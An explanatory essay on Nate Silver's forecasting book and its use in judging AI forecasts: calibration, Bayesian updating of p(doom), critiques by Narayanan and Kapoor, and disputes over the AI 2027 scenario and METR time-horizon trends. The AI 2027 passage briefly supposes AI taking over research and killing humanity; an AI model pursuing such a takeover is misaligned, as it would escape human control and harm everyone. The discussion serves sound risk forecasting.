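# Nate Silver's The Signal and the Noise and the forecasting of AI

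## What The Signal and the Noise says about why predictions fail

*The Signal and the Noise* is a 2012 book by the American statistician Nate Silver about why most predictions fail and what the good ones share. Silver built a system that forecast baseball players' statistics, made a living from poker for a while (WABE, *‘Signal’ And ‘Noise’*), and in 2008 founded FiveThirtyEight, a website that forecast elections. He called 49 of 50 states correctly in that year's presidential race and all 50 in 2012, a few weeks after the book came out. *Mostly I was getting credit for having pointed out the obvious* (Silver, 2015) attributes that success mainly to stating the obvious and most of the rest to luck.

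The signal is the pattern in data that will hold in new cases, and the noise is the accidental variation that will not. In *The Signal and the Noise*, Silver (2012) argues that more data does not by itself give better predictions, because the volume of data keeps growing while the amount of truth to find in it stays roughly constant. An analyst with 100 economic series can compare 4,950 pairs. Even if all the series are unrelated, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will flag about 250 pairs. With 1,000 series, there are 499,500 pairs and about 25,000 false alarms.

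Silver argues that numbers "have no way of speaking for themselves." People interpret them, and predict worse when they forget that they are doing so. He was responding to people like Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, who wrote in 2008 that sheer volume of data would make theory unnecessary. Silver also argues from history that the printing press brought more than a century of religious war before it brought economic growth. That causal story is loose, but the book's case studies don't depend on it.

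### Mortgage ratings and weather forecasts

The first case study is the 2008 financial crisis. Credit rating agencies such as Standard & Poor's and Moody's grade how likely a debt is to be repaid. Before the crisis, they gave their top grade, AAA, to many collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool mortgages and sell claims on the payments in slices, with the safest slice losing money last. An AAA grade meant a 0.12 percent chance of default, but about 28 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs defaulted, more than 200 times the forecast. In *An interview with Nate Silver*, Silver gave LeVine the rounded figures of 0.1 and 30 percent.

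The agencies treated correlated risks as if they were close to independent. Silver explains the error with a simplified CDO that he adapted from Anil Kashyap of the University of Chicago. ItIt contains five mortgages, each with a 5 percent chance of default, and one slice pays out unless all five default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of losing money on that slice is 0.05 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3.2 million. If the mortgages always default together, the chance is 1 in 20, which is 160,000 times higher. The risk for real mortgages is somewhere between the two, but a national fall in house prices affects all of them at once and pushes it toward the higher figure.

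Weather forecasting is the book's main success story. In 1972 the US National Weather Service's three-day forecasts of the high temperature were off by an average of six degrees. By 2012 the average error was three degrees, according to the article by Silver that StatsChat's *Weather forecasting* (2012) quotes. Forecasts of where a hurricane would make landfall became three times as accurate in 25 years.

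The atmosphere is hard to predict because small errors in the starting measurements grow quickly. Meteorologists therefore run a physical model many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the spread of the results to judge how sure to be. Then they correct the output by hand, for example by moving a band of rain east when they know a model tends to put it too far west. *Nate Silver's new book* (2012) quotes Silver's explanation for their success: "they came to accept the imperfections in their knowledge." The climate scientist Judith Curry picked out the same idea before the book was published. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) quotes what Silver called the "prediction paradox": people who are humbler about their ability to predict plan better for the future.

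Silver's standard for judging such forecasts is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. To check this for rain forecasts, one counts how many of the days given a 70 percent chance were wet, then does the same for the other percentages. The check needs many days because luck also affects the count. Over 100 independent forecasts at 70 percent, luck alone typically moves it by four or five in either direction (the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 4.6). A count of 66 is therefore consistent with good calibration, while a count of 50 is strong evidence of a problem. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, since someone who gives the long-run average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but adds no information to the historical record.

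In *Meteorologists are Epistemically Rational*, a 2012 thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, a commenter cites two papers by Eric Bickel as evidence that weather forecasters are well calibrated for some kinds of prediction and poorly calibrated for others, and that they tend to have no skill beyond about five days.

The contrast between the two cases suggests four conditions for good prediction:

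- The forecaster finds out soon, and often, whether the forecast was right. Meteorologists learn the answer within days and can adjust. The agencies' models for these securities met their first serious test in the crisis itself.
- The forecaster has a theory of the process behind the data. Meteorologists have physics. Silver's counterexample is the attacks of September 11, 2001: he thinks the signals were there, but that without a theory of how terrorists might behave nobody put them together.
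- The forecaster gains from being right. Commercial weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain, because viewers resent an unexpected shower more than an unexpected dry day.
- The forecaster states the uncertainty, including uncertainty about the model. Suppose an analyst of the five-mortgage slice had been 95 percent sure that defaults were independent and had given the other 5 percent to perfect correlation. The honest estimate of the risk would have been about 1 in 400. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

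### Bad models or bad incentives

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who worked at the hedge fund D. E. Shaw during the credit crisis, thought Silver had cause and effect backward in his account of the rating agencies. In *Nate Silver confuses cause and effect, ends up defending corruption* (2012), a post on the blog mathbabe, she wrote, "We had bad models because of a corrupt and criminally fraudulent financial system." In her account, the industry needed false ratings to sell its products, and people changed the data to fit the models. She cites William Harrington, a former Moody's analyst, who recalled that an analyst could still talk back and stop a deal in 2004 but no longer could by 2006.

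The cause of bad predictions affects the remedy, because a few good mathematicians can fix a few bad models but not a business that profits from them. O'Neil thinks Silver missed this because he learned his trade in poker, baseball and polling, where accuracy is rewarded. She makes the same complaint about his treatment of medical research, where scientists need positive findings for their careers and drug companies need them for profit. Switching to better statistics would not change either motive.

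The charge that Silver ignored incentives is too strong. *Nate Silver's Signal and Noise* (2013) quotes his chapter on the financial crisis, where he writes that the rating agencies had little reason to compete on quality and that the quality of ratings mattered least to their profits. Readers who replied to O'Neil pointed to the rain forecasts and to his finding that economists predict better when they are anonymous.

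I think O'Neil is nonetheless right about the emphasis.

In the introduction, Silver says he suspects that regulation is "an excuse to avoid looking within ourselves for answers," and he proposes a change of attitude. That helps a forecaster who wants to be right, but it does little when the forecaster's employer would rather not have an accurate forecast. The two explanations can both be true. One of O'Neil's commenters quoted an insider's account of bankers who did not understand their own products and raters who believed what the bankers told them.

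O'Neil ends with a test that complements Silver's conditions. She suggests trusting a model more if its maker loses money when the model is wrong, and looking into it yourself otherwise.

### Chess and thinking machines

Silver discusses machine intelligence most directly in the chapter on chess. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue played a six-game rematch against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov won the first game, but near the end Deep Blue made a rook move with no evident purpose. By Silver's account, Kasparov took the move as a sign that the machine could see very far ahead. In the second game he resigned a position he could have drawn by checking Deep Blue's king forever. *Computers and Predictions* (2017) quotes the reasoning Silver attributes to Kasparov, that the computer could not have miscalculated if it could think twenty moves ahead. Kasparov did not win another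 game and lost the match 3½–2½.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, told Silver that a bug caused the rook move. The program had failed to select a move, so it picked one at random. If so, Kasparov mistook noise for a signal, which is the error the book is about. It is less clear how much the bug affected the result. MacSurfer reports Campbell as saying only that it "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue." Kasparov said that the computer's deep positional play had impressed him, and the moves in the second game that made him suspect human help were good ones.

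Silver concluded that Deep Blue won by calculation and that nobody had built a computer that thinks like a human being, and perhaps nobody would. He was blunter with LeVine, saying that computers do well at tasks with simple rules and a lot of calculation, such as chess and, for the most part, weather forecasting, but that programmers struggled to get one to fold a towel. He called the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of machines that surpass human thinkers "probably wishful thinking" and said he would happily bet a lot of money against machines taking over. AI systems now converse and write software, so they are no longer limited to the rule-bound tasks he described. His bet is harder to judge because he gave neither a date nor a definition of taking over.

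### The book's first use in AI safety

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of smarter-than-human AI, used the book within a year of its publication. In June 2013 its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to develop an objection to MIRI's mission: even if AI is somewhat likely to arrive later this century, how can anyone know what to do about it so far in advance? Sinick's introduction to the project, *Can we know what to do about AI?*, lists Silver's book as background reading alongside *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of expert forecasters. The emails in Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013) show that, of the two books, Sinick read only Silver's.

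Sinick (2013), in *Some highlights from Nate Silver’s “The Signal and the Noise”*, drew seven points from the book. When data is abundant, people are tempted to overfit, which means building a model so closely around past data that it captures noise. Simple models can therefore beat refined ones. Forecasters also neglect the chance that their model is wrong. Averaging several perspectives often helps. People are overconfident, they predict better where feedback is tight, and perverse incentives sometimes explain their failures.

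He also took from the book the advice to check any forecast against the outside view, which is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out rather than on the details of the case at hand. The example is medical research, where a new study may report its result with 95 percent confidence, but when Bayer's laboratories tried to repeat positive findings from medical journals, they could not repeat about two-thirds of them. A reader who knows this should trust the next such finding much less than its stated confidence suggests.

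MIRI's project was itself an attempt at an outside view, using past efforts to foresee or shape events decades away as similar cases. Its most instructive episode concerns *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on population and resource depletion. Sinick first dismissed the book on general grounds. Its authors were about 31 or younger, most had no track record, and they seemed to have missed the obvious point that people substitute one resource for another. (He noted that MIRI's team was similarly young and inexperienced.) Muehlhauser pressed him to look further, and after reading most of the book, Sinick reversed himself. His quick outside view had misled him about its contents, since the book discussed substitution at length, made few strong claims and qualified them with care.

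The other cases were mixed. The chemist Svante Arrhenius modeled the warming effect of carbon dioxide well in 1896, but he badly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels and expected warming to do good. Anyone who had acted on his forecast by burning more of them would probably have done harm. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, predicted that automation would cause a crisis worse than the Great Depression. Sinick judged his views naive, at least in hindsight.

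MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) presents all this as initial findings and says that the project could not yet support "any confident conclusions." The sample was small, and a commenter on Sinick's introduction argued that selection was a worse problem, since many of the cases are famous because somebody turned out to be right, so the ratio of successes to failures means almost nothing. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a later and broader study, reports that it is difficult to learn much from past forecasts of ten years or more, partly because forecasters often stated them too vaguely to score.

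Sinick also used the financial crisis as a historical analogy in a sister project on how well policy-makers would handle the arrival of artificial general intelligence. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) gives his conclusion that the crisis is a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will cope. People in power had been overconfident and neglected unlikely disasters, even though a recession hurt most of them. Sinick based this on a different book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and on what MIRI called a shallow investigation.

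### Which AI forecasts meet the conditions

Silver did not apply his conditions to AI forecasts in 2012, but some AI forecasts meet them much better than others. A forecaster who predicts an AI system's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), or an AI company's revenue at the end of the year, learns the result within months. The forecaster can make dozens of such predictions, check their calibration and drop the methods that fail. These predictions are more like weather forecasts than the mortgage ratings, although a year of AI forecasts provides far fewer independent tests than a year of rain forecasts.

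A forecast of human extinction gets no feedback in time to be useful. If it comes true, nobody is left to learn from it. If humanity survives the decade, that outcome fits a forecast of 5 percent nearly as well as a forecast of 1 percent. Forecasters also have no theory of how advanced AI systems will behave that compares with the physics of the atmosphere. Forecasts of extinction do poorly on O'Neil's test too, since a bet on extinction can never pay the person who wins it. Stating the uncertainty is the only one of the four conditions that a forecaster of extinction can meet by effort alone.

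## Bayesian updating and Silver's estimates of AI risk

Silver's main remedy for bad prediction is to state beliefs as probabilities and revise them with Bayes' theorem, which goes back to the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes. The theorem relates the prior, the probability someone gives a claim before considering a piece of evidence, to the posterior, the probability they should give it afterward. The posterior equals the probability that both the claim is true and the evidence appears, divided by the probability that the evidence appears at all.

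Silver writes this with three letters, in a formula that Open Letters Monthly's *Too Much Signal* reprints:

posterior = xy / (xy + z(1 − x))

Here x is the prior, y is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and z is its probability if the claim is false.

Silver's medical example is a woman in her forties with a positive mammogram. The prior probability that she has breast cancer is 1.4 percent. A mammogram detects 75 percent of cancers, but it also comes back positive for 10 percent of women who don't have cancer. Out of 10,000 women in their forties, 140 have cancer, and 105 of those test positive. Of the 9,860 without cancer, 986 test positive. So 105 of the 1,091 positive results come from women with cancer, and the woman's chance of having it is about 9.6 percent.

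The arithmetic is easier in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the mammogram it is 75/10, or 7.5. The prior odds are 14 to 986, roughly 1 to 70, and multiplying by 7.5 gives roughly 1 to 9.4, which is again a probability of 9.6 percent. If a patient's prior probability of cancer were 30 percent, perhaps because she had found a lump, the same test result would raise it to 76 percent.

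A second positive mammogram would raise the first woman's probability to about 44 percent, but only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. If the same harmless feature of her tissue caused both positive results, the second adds almost no information. The rating agencies made a similar error with mortgages, and readers of AI news can easily make it too, because ten articles may all rely on one test result.

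Silver also applies Bayes's theorem to the attacks of September 11, 2001. He supposes that someone that morning gave a 1-in-20,000 chance to terrorists crashing planes into Manhattan skyscrapers. Planes had hit Manhattan skyscrapers by accident twice in about 25,000 days, so the chance of an accident on any given day was about 1 in 12,500. The first crash then raises the probability of an attack from 0.005 percent to 38 percent, and the second raises it to 99.99 percent. Even a very low prior can rise this much when the evidence would be extremely unlikely if the hypothesis were false. The example makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Silver chose the hypothesis knowing how the day ended.

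### Why Silver wants probabilities, revised often

*The Signal, the Noise, and the Errors* (2014), a post on a blog about statistics and the law, quotes a passage from the end of the book in which Silver concedes that a forecaster's first estimates may be quite poor. He calls them "just a starting point" and says each new piece of information is a chance to improve them. A forecaster who says only that something "could happen" never has to revise that claim.

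Silver also uses Bayes's theorem to model how scientists come to agree. Suppose one person gives a claim a 1 percent chance and another gives it 50 percent. Both then see ten independent pieces of evidence, each three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The first person ends at 99.8 percent and the second above 99.99 percent, so their original disagreement hardly matters. This works only if they agree about the likelihood ratios. Two people who interpret the same event differently can both update correctly and move further apart, and someone who starts at exactly zero will stay there whatever the evidence.

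### The statisticians' objections

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called Silver's advocacy of Bayes his "one misstep" in *What Nate Silver Gets Wrong*, published in *The New Yorker* in January 2013. They thought he dismissed the alternatives unfairly. Most scientists use methods based on the work of the statistician Ronald Fisher, who accepted a finding if chance alone would rarely produce data that extreme. Fisher's approach needs no prior, which helps when nobody agrees on one. Marcus and Davis, like O'Neil, doubted that changing statistical methods would rid science of false findings.

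Their example of a disputed prior is Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many ordinary people gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Before the experiments, one psychologist might have called that result very unlikely, since almost nobody imagines doing it, while another might have called it likely because people obey authority.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University and a leading Bayesian, agreed with much of this but not with the example. He replied that the prior hardly mattered because Milgram's data were so strong. In his view, the real concern was whether the result would carry over to other settings, which significance tests cannot determine. He also thought Bayesian methods could be a revelation to researchers who had learned only hypothesis testing, but not to those who already used sophisticated modern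 non-Bayesian methods.

Gelman's reply works for Milgram but not for AI catastrophe, where nobody has data that strong. The economist Lynne Kiesling raised the general problem in *Reason Book Review, Silver and Weatherall*. Silver favors problems with a clear outcome, such as elections and poker hands, and with priors that fall in a narrow range or that most people would accept. Kiesling asked what happens when the priors vary widely and no common body of experience suggests one, which fairly describes the argument about AI risk.

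Other critics thought Silver used the word "Bayesian" too freely. In *Two reviews of Nate Silver's new book* (2012), the statistician Kaiser Fung thought he exaggerated the value of Bayesian statistics as the cure. *The Signal, the Noise, and the Errors* discusses a successful sports bettor whom Silver presents as a Bayesian because his probabilities change with every new piece of information. To be a Bayesian, the bettor would have to change them by the amount Bayes' theorem requires, and Silver gives no evidence that he does. Silver also says the army trained soldiers in these techniques with good results, but the study behind that claim gave twelve volunteers feedback on how well calibrated they were and had nothing to do with Bayes' theorem.

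The same post identifies a mistake by Silver that Bayes' theorem ought to prevent. Through 1997, the league of the Super Bowl winner had "predicted" the direction of the stock market in 28 of 31 years. Silver writes that a standard test, taken literally, would put the probability that this arose from chance alone at about 1 in 4.7 million. The test actually gives the probability of so close a match if football and the market are unrelated, which can be very different from the probability that they are unrelated given the match. In the mammogram example, a healthy woman has a 10 percent chance of testing positive, but a woman who tests positive has a 90 percent chance of being healthy.

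Larry Wasserman, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that Silver is a frequentist rather than a Bayesian. Frequentists treat probability as a long-run frequency and judge a method by how often it gives the right answer over many uses. Silver calls calibration perhaps the most important test of a forecast, and calibration is a test of long-run frequencies.

Gelman answered in *Yes, checking calibration of probability forecasts is part of Bayesian statistics* (2012), noting that the first chapter of his own textbook, *Bayesian Data Analysis*, includes a calibration check. He distinguished the frequentist standard from the Bayesian one. Frequentists want a method to perform well whatever the true value of the unknown quantity, so a pollster's 95 percent interval should contain the candidate's real support 95 percent of the time, whatever that support is. Bayesians group cases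 by the forecast they received. Silver does this with rain, so his checks are Bayesian by that standard. Wasserman replied that a rain forecast involves no such unknown quantity, only a series of numbers and a series of wet or dry days. Gelman was content to call the calculation both Bayesian and frequentist.

The two men agreed that Bayesians and frequentists alike should check their probabilities against outcomes, and that matters more than the label. Bayes' theorem keeps a person's beliefs consistent with one another, but someone who starts from a silly prior can update it correctly for years, still be badly wrong, and find out only by checking against outcomes.

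### Silver's statements on AI since 2024

Silver had dismissed machine takeover in 2012. In *On the Edge* (2024), his book about poker players, venture capitalists and other professional risk-takers, he took it seriously enough to discuss p(doom), a person's probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. (Definitions vary by speaker, which makes the figures hard to compare.)

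The book also introduces the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions by how much they disrupt society. *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* explains that the scale is logarithmic, like the earthquake scale, so each whole step stands for a tenfold increase. Silver puts electricity and the internet at 8 and agriculture and the printing press at 9, while an invention at 10 would begin a new epoch.

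The scale separates the size of AI's effects from whether they are good or bad, which helps in estimating p(doom). Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that AI reaches 9 or higher, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it does, and a 0.5 percent chance if it doesn't. Their p(doom) is then 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.005, or 8.3 percent. Rapid progress in AI is evidence about whether it will reach 9, but may be very weak evidence about whether catastrophe would follow.

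In January 2025, in the newsletter "It's time to come to grips with AI," Silver professed "relative agnosticism" and put his own p(doom) in line with an expert range of 5 to 10 percent. This is a reasonable prior for someone who doesn't claim special knowledge, though it is borrowed from experts. That August, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that AI had progressed at about the 40th percentile of what he had expected a year earlier. Here Silver followed his own advice by comparing an outcome with a range he had in mind beforehand. The outcome was close to the middle of that range, so it gave him little reason to change his estimate.

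In "The singularity won't be gentle," from early 2026, Silver declined to state his priors. On November 24, 2026, he published "AI is moving way too fast." In a note the same day, Silver (2026) quoted a passage from it that calls the situation "increasingly unhinged." He finds it insane that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are racing toward an AI that improves itself to superhuman ability without a confident plan to control it. In the passage, he gives the missing plan as a reason for his view but doesn't state a probability.

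In the book, an update needs a prior, evidence, a judgment of how strong the evidence is, and a posterior. On AI, Silver gave a prior of 7 percent in January 2025 and perhaps the evidence in November 2026. He is now more alarmed, or at least more vocal, but his statements don't show whether his estimate has risen to 10 percent or to 40.

Silver may not have changed his estimate at all. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, so someone who had always believed that figure could call the AI race insane without revising it. His complaint is about what the companies are doing, and the case for it was already strong at his old estimate.

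Still, Silver has held himself to a stricter standard before. After Donald Trump won the Republican nomination in 2016, Silver published a list of his own mistakes. *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016) discusses one item on the list, Silver's conclusion that he had been "too frequentist" and that his prior for Trump should have been 10 to 12 percent. Readers could dispute both his explanation of the error and the number he proposed.

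### What an explicit update would look like

The lower end of Silver's range gives a prior of 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, for the hypothesis that AI as companies are now building it leads to catastrophe. If some evidence is three times as probable when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 19 and the posterior is 3/22, or about 14 percent. The same evidence would raise a prior of 10 percent to 25 percent. Silver would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 to move from 5 percent to even odds.

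The multiplication is easy, but the likelihood ratio of 3 is hard to defend. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes a statement from September 2026 that could serve as evidence. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Someone might think such a statement 60 percent likely by now if AI is on course for catastrophe and 20 percent likely if it isn't, which gives a ratio of 3. Someone else might expect worried people to join safety teams and say such things in either case. If that person puts the figures at 60 and 50 percent, the ratio is 1.2 and the posterior is only 6 percent.

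Updating also risks counting the same evidence twice. Anyone who already knew in January 2025 that the companies had no such plan had presumably allowed for it in the 5 percent. Only what they have learned since then is new evidence, such as the companies' failure to produce a plan in nearly two more years.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject the 5 percent figure itself, before any multiplication. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a skeptic of a probability, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

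One way to estimate a risk is to take the outside view, as a car insurer does when it counts past accidents. This requires a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to learn from. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

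Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. This is possible for asteroids, the exception among extinction risks, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

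That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers." They cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave 0.38 percent. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. In Silver's model of scientific consensus, people converge if they share evidence and agree on what it means, so at least one of those conditions was not met.

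Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't settle which forecasters to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the first to score reliably better under a standard scoring rule. They conclude that systematic overestimation of very rare events is "simply empirically undetectable."

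That conclusion is too strong. The number is so large because the rare events are mixed in with ordinary ones and the two forecasters get different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to each of a thousand independent events whose real chance is one in a million expects about ten of them to happen. When none does, the error is obvious. This is of limited help to a Bayesian, though, because a good record on rare bankruptcies or storms may not carry over to forecasts of how superintelligent AI will behave.

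Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim to public policy and don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts. They argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, and that a forecaster's guess of 10 percent doesn't provide one.

### The Bayesian reply

The writer Scott Alexander had defended such probabilities a few months earlier in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues mainly that people who avoid rough numbers have to use vaguer words instead. An expert who calls a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely" might mean 5 percent or 25 percent, and a space agency would want to know which. Someone who gives a number also isn't claiming to know more than they do. They would give a 50 percent chance of heads for a fair coin, and the same for a coin they knew was biased without knowing which way. The probability describes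 how likely each outcome is, and a listener can ask how much evidence lies behind it.

Alexander grants that people should be less confident in probabilities about AI than in most others, but he denies that anyone is wholly ignorant. Total ignorance would mean a p(doom) of 50 percent, he says, and most people who object to that figure do so because they know that technologies rarely destroy the world. The 50 percent figure is itself doubtful, since it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the outcomes were extinction, utopia and everything in between, ignorance would give each a third. But he is still right that people who call 50 percent absurd have already begun to reason toward a number.

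Updating can also be useful for one-off events. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's probability that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 was 34 percent on December 15, 2021, 45 percent on January 28, 2022, and 70 percent by February 11. Before Russia invaded on February 24, newspaper analysts were still flatly predicting that it wouldn't. However, this question was resolved within months.

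Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that assigning a probability to a unique event is fine in principle. They object that these particular estimates have almost no basis. The dispute is therefore about what a government should do when every available estimate is bad, and the Bayesian has the stronger argument, because a decision still depends on a probability even if nobody states it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a judgment about probabilities, and a reader replied to their essay that uncertainty applies to both sides. They make a stronger case for policies that do some good across the whole range of estimates, since a Bayesian with a very uncertain prior would often choose the same ones.

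Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, which offer a way to test the larger dispute. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argue that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet, which is an 8 on Silver's scale. Someone who expects a 10 should predict different things about the next few years. If both sides write down their predictions with probabilities, the likelihood ratios will follow from the results.

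## Overfitting, extrapolation and AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Many start from a curve drawn through past progress, and Silver's book covers two ways such a curve can mislead.

An overfitted model fits the noise in past data. Silver compares someone who builds one to a student of lock-picking who gets a few practice locks of different colors and comes back with the combination for each color. The method works perfectly on the practice locks but not on any others. The usual check is to set aside some of the data, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts the part set aside.

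Extrapolation is using a model outside the range of the data behind it. It can fail even when the model fits that data well, because the process may change. Silver's example is the early AIDS epidemic in the United States, which had 99 cumulative cases through 1980 and 11,148 through 1984. Extending that growth gave about 270,000 cases by 1995, but the actual number was about 560,000. Silver adds that a realistic margin of error would have run from 35,000 to 1.8 million, since small errors in a growth rate compound every year.

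### Japan's earthquakes before Fukushima

The book's main example of overfitting concerns the Gutenberg-Richter law, which relates the size of earthquakes to how often they happen:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude M or greater, a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. When b is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. A region that has a magnitude 7 every 3 years should have a magnitude 8 every 30 years and a magnitude 9 every 300. The law is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale for N.

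The earthquake record for northeastern Japan from 1964 to early March 2011 followed such a line up to about magnitude 7.5 and then dropped below it. A forecaster could keep the straight line or bend it to follow the last few points. By Silver's calculation, the straight line gave a magnitude 9 earthquake about once in 300 years, and the bent line about once in 13,000. Over a nuclear plant's 40-year life, the chance of such an earthquake is about 12 percent by the straight line and about 0.3 percent by the bent one. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake of about magnitude 9 struck, and its tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

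The evidence for the bend was weak. Even if the straight line is right and a magnitude 8 earthquake comes every 30 years on average, a 47-year record has about a 1 in 5 chance of containing none. Some seismologists did have a geological explanation for the bend, arguing that the old, dense sea floor there could not produce the largest earthquakes. A single earthquake can't prove them wrong, but this one was about 43 times as probable under the straight line as under the bent one.

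The straight line was also an extrapolation, since the record contained no magnitude 9 earthquake. It deserved more trust because the same law fits earthquakes worldwide.

### Silver's objections to AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. In one ending AI kills humanity, and in the other the leading company slows down and keeps control. The authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who ranked first in RAND's forecasting initiative.

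Silver gave the authors feedback on a draft around February 2025. He explained his objections in *Will AI Radically Change the World by 2027?* (2025), an episode of Risky Business, the podcast he hosts with the writer Maria Konnikova. He called the scenario "an amazing project," thought its account of the period up to 2026 was smart and detailed, and credited the authors with accurate past predictions. His doubts were mostly about its account of the period after that.

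First, rapid growth can slow. Someone extrapolating Japan's GDP in the 1980s might have concluded that Japan would take over the world, but its economy then barely grew for decades. Silver thought continued rapid progress in AI might be the most likely outcome, but that nobody could assume it from first principles.

He also expected bottlenecks, since the world's fastest computer is no use during a power outage and politics is often the slowest step in a country that takes years to build a subway station. He said he "would literally wager money" against nanobots and brain uploading arriving on the scenario's timeline, though he might give them some probability if that timeline were doubled.

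Finally, Silver asked where the politics was. The draft had no character recognizable as Donald Trump, and Silver thought it underestimated how much the public would turn against AI. The published version gives the fictional company OpenBrain a worse approval rating than the draft did, which Silver took as a sign that the authors had listened.

These are objections to extrapolation, and overfitting doesn't come into them. They are also hard to turn into a date. The standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, has the formula

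L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k the growth rate and t₀ the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, it is almost identical to the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early data virtually unchanged, so early data can't show where the ceiling is. Silver said much the same on the podcast: a curve may start to bend, and "we can't tell until later."

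### The dispute over the timeline model

The scenario's dates drew on a separate timeline model, which relied on data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. For each AI model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length, measured by the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and that an AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

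In March 2025 METR reported that the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Steady doubling is exponential growth and plots as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as the Gutenberg-Richter law does.

The timeline model also gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the later ones together with it take

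T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

so the horizon becomes infinite after 10T months. With a first doubling of five months, that is a little over four years, whether the horizon starts at one hour or one second.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous critic titotal (2025), argued that the model lacked both a strong theory and a good match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* describes trying the simulation code before titotal's critique and setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious. METR's own analysis also counts against superexponential growth. An exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which, like the model's superexponential curve, becomes infinite at a finite date.

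The authors had an argument for the steeper curve. Skilled people can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that matches them at everything should have no limit on its horizon, and the trend must steepen at some point to get there. But this argument doesn't establish when the steepening starts or how strong it is.

Lifland checked titotal's article before it was published, agreed with some of the criticisms and promised changes to the write-up. He released an updated model in June 2025, which titotal thought answered some objections but not most of them. Lifland still considered it the "least bad" model available. He argued that publishing a flawed model shows readers where a forecast comes from and lets people like titotal criticize it.

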